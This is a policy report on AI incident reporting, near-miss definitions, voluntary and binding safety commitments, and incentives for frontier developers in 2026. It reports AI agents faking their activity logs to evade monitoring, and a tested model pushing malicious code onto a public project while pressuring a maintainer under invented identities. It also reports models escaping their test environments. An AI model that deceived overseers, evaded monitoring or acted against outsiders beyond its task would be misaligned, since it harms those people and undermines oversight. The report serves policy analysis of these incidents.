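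Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated and found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. The hack may therefore have been reportable after all, depending on whether one judges that the deception also demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, thinks this is unclear. If a state official and a senior legislator can't tell whether the best-known AI incident of the year met the definition, a company lawyer with a 15-day deadline will probably choose the reading that requires less work.

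On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also lower the catastrophic-risk threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). OpenAI, which opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

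### Sharing, reporting and responding

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety forum, warned against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one activity. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of findings and warnings, usually voluntary and in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it, mostly by the developer's own staff.

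An engineer who discovers a new way past a model's safeguards and warns other developers is sharing information. If a criminal uses the same method to injure people, the developer has to report the incident to the state. When the developer's staff block the method and close the criminal's account, they are responding to the incident.

Companies want the three kept apart mainly because they fear that sharing will trigger a duty to report. If warning a competitor about a weakness also meant notifying a regulator, lawyers would advise engineers to say less. The Forum adds that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also objects to short deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Finally, it warns that governments may require reports without hiring anyone who can act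 on them.

These points are sensible, but the proposed division also suits the companies. The Forum would generally leave near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, to voluntary sharing. Its members have had an agreement for this since March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have joined so far. The Forum is still exploring how to share with governments, so a near miss that one company shares under the agreement could currently reach the other five but no regulator.

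### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times. To measure the models' full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the team then found that an agent had acted without authorisation against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

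AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It investigated and found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It notified GitHub, where the agents had been active, contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August.

The model was trying to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no legitimate solution existed, which may have encouraged it to look for illegitimate ones. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI can't yet say when or to what extent the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

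Counting the events is difficult too. AISI lists 19 actions but says they were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit catalogue, records the whole episode as one incident (*Incident 1633*). Two companies with the same events could therefore report totals of 1 and 19, depending on whether they count episodes or actions.

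### Incident, near miss or test result

AISI declared a "security incident" on the day. In information security, the term usually means that a person or system did something unauthorised, whether or not anyone was harmed. The definitions in AI law mostly depend on harm, and they lead to different conclusions about what counts as an incident.

| Definition | Does the case meet it? | Who had to report it? |
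|---|---|---|
| OECD, incident | Probably not, because AISI found no harm | Nobody |
| OECD, hazard | Yes | Nobody |
| AI Act, serious incident | Apparently not, because none of the listed harms occurred | Nobody; otherwise Anthropic and OpenAI |
| SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived outsiders, not its developer | Nobody; otherwise Anthropic and OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, and its duties had not begun | Nobody |
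| AB 1, if it passes | Probably, as a loss of control | Anthropic and OpenAI, within 24 hours |

The European and American reporting duties fall on the developer, but in this case the tester discovered the problem and held the evidence. A developer can report such an event only if the tester shares what it found. AISI did share this with the developer, but the laws do not require outside testers to pass anything on.

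Whether AB 1 covers this case is also debatable. The model did not escape from anything, because AISI had given it internet access. A lawyer could argue that AISI therefore never lost control, since it had chosen not to set that boundary. The better view is probably that an agent pressing a stranger to accept malicious code is out of its operator's control, however it got online.

The episode was a near miss for the people who use the software project, though there is also a case for calling it a test result. The public cannot use Mythos 5 in that configuration, and AISI tests models to discover this kind of behaviour, but the software maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

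### Whether companies should have to report near misses

A definition based on harm makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. If the maintainer had been tired and accepted the code, Mythos 5 would have behaved no worse, but the consequences might have been serious enough to require a report. A government that wants to know how models behave would learn as much from the failed attempt as from a successful one.

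Near misses also give earlier warning. Suppose one in every 100 unauthorised actions by AI agents does serious harm. A regulator that hears only about serious harm will wait, on average, for 100 unauthorised actions before its first report, and there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it will hear nothing from the first 100. A regulator that also hears about near misses could start asking questions after the first few.

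The events of summer 2026 suggest that an earlier warning would have helped. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that in May it had detected irregular activity by its agents. On 30 July, two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its own models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a mistake in an outside firm's test environment that left the models connected to the internet. AISI concedes that it was too slow to revisit its own policy on internet access. A report in May would have given other testers a reason to check their settings, though it is unclear whether it would have led AISI to act sooner.

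Companies' strongest objection to reporting near misses is legal exposure. A report is a written admission that something went wrong and may be useful to a prosecutor or claimant. The fear is realistic, since California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, but the state can still act on them. Without some legal protection, companies have a reason to define near misses narrowly or avoid looking for them.

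The other objection is that regulators would get more trivial reports than they could handle. When Anthropic searched its past test transcripts for signs of internet access, the first scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found four incidents, all of which it already knew about, and nothing else as severe. A duty to report every sign of unexpected internet access would therefore be useless.

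But the same search weakens the objection, because Anthropic narrowed the 9.2 million to four. A narrow trigger would produce a manageable number of reports. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent takes unauthorised action against a person or system outside the developer's or tester's control. This rule would have covered the British test, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own cases, but not a model that tries to bypass a restriction inside its test environment, fails and stops. It would also meet the Forum's demand for precise definitions. Companies could continue to share less serious anomalies voluntarily.

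### What aviation and cybersecurity can teach

The Forum recommends learning from aviation, where the evidence for near-miss reporting is unusually good. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The accident led the United States to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

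Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an accidental violation within ten days. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. This supports the Forum's argument that people share more when they don't expect punishment, and shows that a well-staffed office can handle a large volume of reports.

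Aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting systems, and the more serious near misses go into the compulsory one. EU law requires pilots and airlines to report, within 72 hours, many events that endangered an aircraft without damaging it, including near-collisions. Aviation's example therefore does not support leaving all near misses to voluntary sharing.

Voluntary reporting is probably less reliable in AI than in aviation, because the developer may hold the only record when an AI agent misbehaves in an internal test. Several people usually witness a near-collision between aircraft, including a controller who works for neither airline, so a pilot who stays silent risks being exposed by someone else. Each AI report may also be useful for a shorter time. Aircraft of one type behave in much the same way, but developers change their models every few months, so a lesson from one model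 may not apply to the next.

Cybersecurity is closer to AI in its technology. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a significant incident includes one that is "capable of causing" severe disruption, so companies must sometimes report before any harm occurs. The directive also addresses the Forum's worry about deadlines by splitting the report into stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month. A company can send the early warning before it knows the cause. A hacked company is usually a victim, whereas a developer reporting its own model's attack on somebody else is closer to a suspect and has more reason to delay. This strengthens the case for a fixed deadline.

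### A common form and an international centre

A developer with customers worldwide could have to report the same event under several laws. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, so that one report could satisfy both (codified text on CounselStack).

The OECD has tried to make incident reports comparable across countries. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory. The items include what happened, what harm resulted and what kind of AI system was involved. A government can use the framework and still set its own threshold for when a company must file a report.

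Comparable forms would help researchers find patterns, but they would not resolve the disagreement over near misses. If Europe collects reports only of serious harms and California also collects reports of loss-of-control cases, their totals will differ even if everyone completes the form correctly.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, suggested that this work could grow into an international AI incident response centre. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists the centre's legal authority and governance among the unresolved questions. The centre's name refers to response, but so far the OECD has built a tool for reporting. The Forum's distinction is useful here because reporting and response require different staff and powers.

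Nuclear safety has a precedent. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency passes on the information and can arrange help, but the state concerned still has to deal with its own reactor. An AI centre on this model would need a duty to notify, staff on call and a list of people to warn.

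The international body would not need the power to switch off a model, which governments would be reluctant to give it. California may take that power itself. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

In the British case, AISI contained the agents within an hour, faster than an international centre could have convened a call. The centre would have been more useful afterwards, for warning everyone else who was testing the same models with open internet access. AISI published its account a week later. To send a warning sooner, the centre would have needed someone to tell it about a case that, by AISI's account, had caused no harm.

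## Voluntary commitments and binding duties

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it could not fine developers for failing to report. Developers still had a reason to comply, because the same administration had forced one of them to withdraw two models in June.

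Labels such as "voluntary" and "binding" are only a rough guide to how much a promise constrains a company. It is more useful to ask who wrote its terms, who judges compliance and what the consequences of a breach are.

### From pledge to statute

Governments and companies use six main instruments, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- A pledge states values or intentions without naming an act that anyone could check.
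- A voluntary commitment is a public promise to do something more definite, which no law compels the company to keep.
- A code of practice explains how to comply with a duty, usually one that a law states only in general terms.
- A contract binds the parties that sign it, and each can sue the other.
- A licence is permission from the state for something that would otherwise be illegal.
- A statutory duty applies to everyone the law describes, whether or not they agreed to it.

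Suppose a developer has an obligation, in one of these forms, to let an outside evaluator test each new model before release, but launches a model without the test.

| Instrument | Who wrote the words | Who judges the launch | What the launch costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The signatories and their host | Nobody in particular | Some criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies, often with a government | The company itself, then journalists and researchers | Reputation |
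| Code of practice | Experts and companies, under a regulator | The regulator | Its easiest way of showing that it obeys the law behind the code |
| Contract | Both parties | A court or arbitrator | Damages, or the contract |
| Licence | The state | The licensing authority, in advance | Its permission to operate |
| Statutory duty | The legislature | A regulator and the courts | A fine or a court order |

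The order is only rough because the penalty matters as much as the legal form. California's SB 53 is a statute, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu notes, so the maximum fine would be less than a millionth of that valuation. Losing a large government contract would hurt the company far more. The EU's AI Act is a more serious threat, since the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

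Some promises combine features of voluntary commitments and binding duties. Under SB 53, a large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks it. This gives the framework some legal force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

Even a voluntary commitment can have legal effects. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, and shareholders can sue one that misleads them. But these cases depend on whether somebody relied on a false statement, and a promise to "prioritise safety" is hard to prove false.

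### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. They made eight promises:

1. test models for dangers before release, with some help from outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
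4. encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways for people to tell when AI has produced a piece of content;
6. publish what their models can and can't do;
7. research the risks that AI poses to society;
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change.

The White House negotiated the wording of the voluntary commitments with the companies but assigned nobody to check compliance. The commitments were to last until regulations covered much the same issues, and Congress has not passed any.

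Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each of the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

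Companies may protect their models better than the 17% suggests. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for public evidence, and a company may protect its weights well but say little about how, since the details would help a thief. Some signatories also mostly build products on other companies' models, so a promise about frontier weights barely applies to them. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep their promises, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

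A company can score highly even if the commitments did not change its behavior. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models and published their limitations without any promise to the White House, because customers and researchers also wanted this. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require comparing the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but almost every large American developer signed.

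### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more signed later. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, each promised to publish a safety framework that defined the level at which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below that level.

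METR, a non-profit evaluator that tracks published frameworks, listed 12 companies in December 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one ten months after the deadline. The 12 included most of the leading American developers, so the frameworks covered a larger share of frontier development than of signatories. The count doesn't measure the frameworks' quality. The companies mostly set capability thresholds without specifying how much risk is intolerable, and they can rewrite their own frameworks, as OpenAI began to do in August 2026.

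In August 2025, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, weeks before it published a detailed account of the model's safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The dispute went no further because the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results and named no one to decide whether a company had complied.

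The frameworks nevertheless gave legislators a practice to copy, which the 2023 commitments had not. When California required large developers to publish frameworks in September 2025, the law's main targets already had them. That probably made the bill easier to pass, and it meant the law mainly affected companies that might otherwise have weakened or abandoned their frameworks.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

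On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed an accord on frontier models. Five were chief executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The sixth was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

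Each company promises four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them "in unintended ways".
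2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

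*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond the environments meant to contain them during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law.

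In this report's terms, the accord is a voluntary commitment because it creates no legal requirement or penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable that the companies had agreed with the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

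| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review | End of January 2027 |

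Observers disagree on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, refers to "binding deadlines" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the same promises as voluntary. LaCasse may mean only that the dates are fixed, as "binding" often does in business, whereas a lawyer would expect missing a binding deadline to have a consequence.

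The deadlines also come in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check against. A company could sensibly bring the auditor in early to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work.

### What the accord leaves undefined

The largest gap is in what the audit covers. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company sets that standard. If a company designs a filter to catch 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and it does, the auditor can report success without asking whether missing one request in ten is acceptable.

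The accord and its timetable leave several other questions open:

- **When the audit must end.** The companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, but no date is set for the auditors to finish.
- **Who sees the results.** The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public, although one stated aim is to give the public confidence.
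- **What makes an auditor independent.** A firm that depends on the developer for most of its income might qualify.
- **Which models count.** The duties concern "frontier models", with no threshold of computation or capability.
- **What a bad result means.** The company should fix the problem, but it does not have to delay a launch or stop using the model in the meantime.

Some of this could come later. The companies have promised to write standards together, and they could adapt a framework for AI safety audits that a startup called AIUC published in 2025, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI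 task force* (Daws, 2026). It is normal to start with a short agreement and leave the details to a later body. Meanwhile, however, the six companies may each hire a different kind of auditor to do a different job, and all report that they have kept the promise.

### Accepting responsibility, or only a start

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. His claim has some merit. The chief executives, or in OpenAI's case the president, personally signed a text stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". If a model from one of these companies does serious harm, the company's managers will find it hard to argue that safety was the customer's or the government's problem. The December timetable is vague, but unlike the 2023 commitments, it gives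 outsiders dates on which they can ask whether a company has done what it promised.

Amodei, who signed the accord but wants slower frontier development, called it only "a start", and it does not slow development. Deutscher reports that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices and that such controls do not always work, as when the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. OpenAI already had internal controls, so an accord asking for them would not have prevented that incident.

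The disagreement is partly about the word "responsibility". The six companies clearly accepted responsibility in the sense of taking on a task. Responsibility can also mean answering to somebody for the result, and the accord names nobody outside each company for it to answer to. Amodei has the stronger argument on this second meaning, and the accord's mention of future laws partly supports him. But the two men also want different things. Sacks is content for the industry to police itself, and Amodei would not consider that enough under any definition of responsibility.

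### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is longer and more detailed than the American accord and includes promises by governments as well as companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, while Google and Meta signed only the American accord. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions.

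The strength of each promise depends mainly on its verb. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains these:

| Subject | Who promises | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to shut down a model, including during training | Developers | "Commit to implement" |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" |
| Testing by independent evaluators | Developers | Commit to "support", "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
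| People stripping the safeguards from open models | Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "Commit to offer" |
| Legal liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" |
| An international mechanism for sharing incidents | Everyone | "Exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The shutdown promise is the firmest, and it goes beyond the White House accord. It covers models in training and internal use, where several of the incidents of summer 2026 began. An outsider could check it by asking a developer to demonstrate a shutdown. The promise on independent testing is much weaker, because the developer decides when testing is appropriate. The testing must also be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that currently allows little testing could claim to comply without changing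 anything.

The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. In the European Union, this adds little to what the law already requires. In the United States, where most of the leading signatories are based, there is currently nothing to comply with because no federal authority has set such standards for frontier models.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call is too weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) adds that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it. Both criticisms are fair, but the soft wording made the Call easy to join. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appeared on the Dutch government's list of signatories a day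 after the first six countries signed.

Governments have published differing copies of the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The host's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy add "verification" to the list. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and four civil society groups are on the Canadian list of signatories but not on the Dutch one. These differences probably reflect late editing rather than a hidden dispute, and they have no legal effect. But the omission of "verification" from the Canadian copy is unfortunate, because verification means checking whether others keep their promises.

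### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are a pledge published on 4 December 2026. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on shared principles. The ten resulting principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", a fair distribution of its benefits and burdens, and protection of the environment. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they also leave humans responsible for the most consequential decisions.

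It is unclear whether the companies committed to the principles or only helped develop them. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, reports that they agreed to the principles, and LaCasse calls them signatories. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes the principles as "drawn up with" the companies. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) is the most cautious, referring only to people who "contributed to the development" of the principles, among them participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. George Osborne of OpenAI said that the company welcomed the principles, but a company that contributes to principles and welcomes them has not necessarily promised to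 follow them.

The foundation's own statement largely settles that the Dumfries principles are not binding, though LaCasse considers this unclear. The foundation says its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices. The Paris Call at least includes acts that a developer could fail to perform, but nobody could say with confidence that a company had broken a Dumfries principle. The principles are too vague for that, just as the New Delhi declaration's standard of "robust" is too vague for anyone to say whether a model meets it.

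A pledge can still be useful when it leads people to state positions that others can hold them to. At the launch, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, argued for building AI as a tool and not as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". Critics could quote him if Google DeepMind later builds such a system. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thought engineers were responsible for turning the principles into practice. That would mean settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and the result would be closer to a code of practice.

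### How voluntary is the American testing framework?

The June 2026 executive order that called for the 30-day previews expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a company can refuse a preview and launch anyway.

The government's other actions make this harder to believe. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

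Export controls are a powerful tool for this purpose. They restrict who may receive a technology, and American rules treat sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A developer that can't reliably tell its foreign users and employees from its American ones may have to withdraw a product from everyone. The developer also has little chance of a quick court ruling in its favour, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

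A reasonable test of "voluntary" is whether a company could refuse without the government making it worse off for refusing. The evidence from June does not quite show that the framework fails this test, because the administration finalised the framework only in August, so the withdrawal can't have been a punishment for declining to join. A defender could add that every voluntary arrangement exists alongside laws that the state may use for other reasons. If officials honestly believed that Anthropic's models endangered national security, they would have acted whether or not anyone was planning a testing scheme.

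But a company deciding whether to join in August knew what had happened in June. Even without an explicit threat, it could see that the department could stop a release and that good relations with the government might make this less likely. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, shorter than the longest preview under the framework, but Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that it would be so brief. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute, another request that was difficult to refuse. The order is voluntary in its legal form, but the word is misleading about the choice developers face.

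An informal licence may be worse for developers than a formal one. When a company applies to a medicines regulator, it knows what evidence to submit, gets reasons if the regulator refuses, and can appeal. The American framework, by contrast, depends on a classified threshold. The public loses too, because it can't find out what the government asked for, what the tests found or why a model came back on sale.

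The informal approach is faster. The Commerce Department could act in June without waiting for Congress, which might have taken years to write a licensing law for a technology that changes every few months. Congress could keep much of that speed by passing a short statute that retains the 30-day preview and adds a public definition of the models it covers, a deadline for the government's answer and a right of appeal. The statute would create the licensing system that the order disclaims, but developers would at least know what a licence required.

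## How incentives can be aligned

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its competitors a month's lead. Promises and laws do not remove that disadvantage, so they tend to fail unless something rewards developers for testing or penalizes them for skipping it.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies have similar models almost ready, and each can either test for longer or ship early. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and not causing a disaster.

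| | B tests longer | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A ships early** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by shipping early and 3 by testing. If B ships early, A gets 2 by shipping early and 1 by testing. Either way, A gets 1 more by shipping early. The same is true for B, so both ship early and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that competition could push frontier developers into a race to the bottom on safety, whether or not anyone intends to cut corners.

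A reward worth more than 1 for testing makes testing the better choice for A, whether B tests or ships. With a reward of 1.5, A gets 4.5 by testing when B tests, compared with 4 for shipping. When B ships, A gets 2.5 by testing, compared with 2 for shipping.

A penalty for shipping early works if its size (F) times the chance that somebody imposes it (p) is more than 1:

p × F > 1

The two companies might also keep testing without outside help, because they release models repeatedly. Suppose each tests its models until the other ships early, then ships early itself in every later round. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so it ends up worse off if it values each round at more than half the one before. But a company that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

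Real companies may value the outcomes differently. A company that thought an early release would probably cause a disaster would test its system regardless of what its competitor did. Some evidence suggests that the leading companies prefer mutual restraint to a race. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run three of its main competitors, all supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). However, companies can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up until one of them has to slow down first.

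### What a vague definition costs

Suppose a law penalises companies for releasing a model they have not "tested" but does not define the word. A company that spent an afternoon running automated questions can argue that it complied, so a regulator will find a breach harder to prove. If the chance of a penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the penalty must exceed 10 instead of 5 to deter early shipping.

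Vagueness can also hurt a company that did test, because a regulator might wrongly decide that its tests don't count. If that happens with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 1. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.05, the penalty has to exceed about 6.7. If p falls to 0.1 and q stays the same, the penalty has to exceed 20.

Rewards have the same problem. If half of the companies that ship early can pass as having tested, they also collect the reward, which must then be worth more than 2 to change any company's choice.

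A clear definition therefore partly substitutes for a heavy fine, which gives some companies a reason to resist clear definitions. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that ambiguity preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and that fixed triggers limit its managers' discretion.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour rewards a company that follows a recognised standard by protecting it from some legal claims. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that suffer a data breach a defence against certain lawsuits if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, protects some companies that discover their own violations, for example through red teaming, so they have one less reason to avoid looking for them.

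Protecting companies from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard motivates them only to the extent that they expect to be sued. A developer that expects few lawsuits will not delay a launch to qualify. If the standard is weak, injured people lose their claims and get little safety in return, because companies will do only what the standard lists.

Legislators can reduce the second problem by requiring companies to keep up with the standard. Ohio, for example, gives companies a year to comply with changes to a framework before they lose the defence. Legislators can also let a claimant overcome the defence by proving that the company knew of a danger the standard had missed. But frontier AI does not yet have a standard precise enough for a court to decide whether a company followed it, so a broad safe harbour would be premature.

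### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which ought to make it weigh that harm before a launch. It works best for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace. If shipping a month early adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $10 billion, the expected damages are $10 million, and a leading developer could easily earn more than that in the extra month. The deterrent is weaker still for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt whether it caused $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion.

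Insurance can bring the cost of AI harm forward, because an insurer charges a premium every year and can demand tests before it offers cover. AIUC, a startup that published a framework for AI audits, combines audits with insurance. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which suggests that some insurers would prefer not to cover the risk.

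American nuclear power is a partial model for aligning incentives. Each operator must carry $500 million of insurance for a site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which makes about $16 billion available. Each operator can therefore lose money when another is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums. But the law also caps what the operators owe, so somebody else has to bear any loss above the cap.

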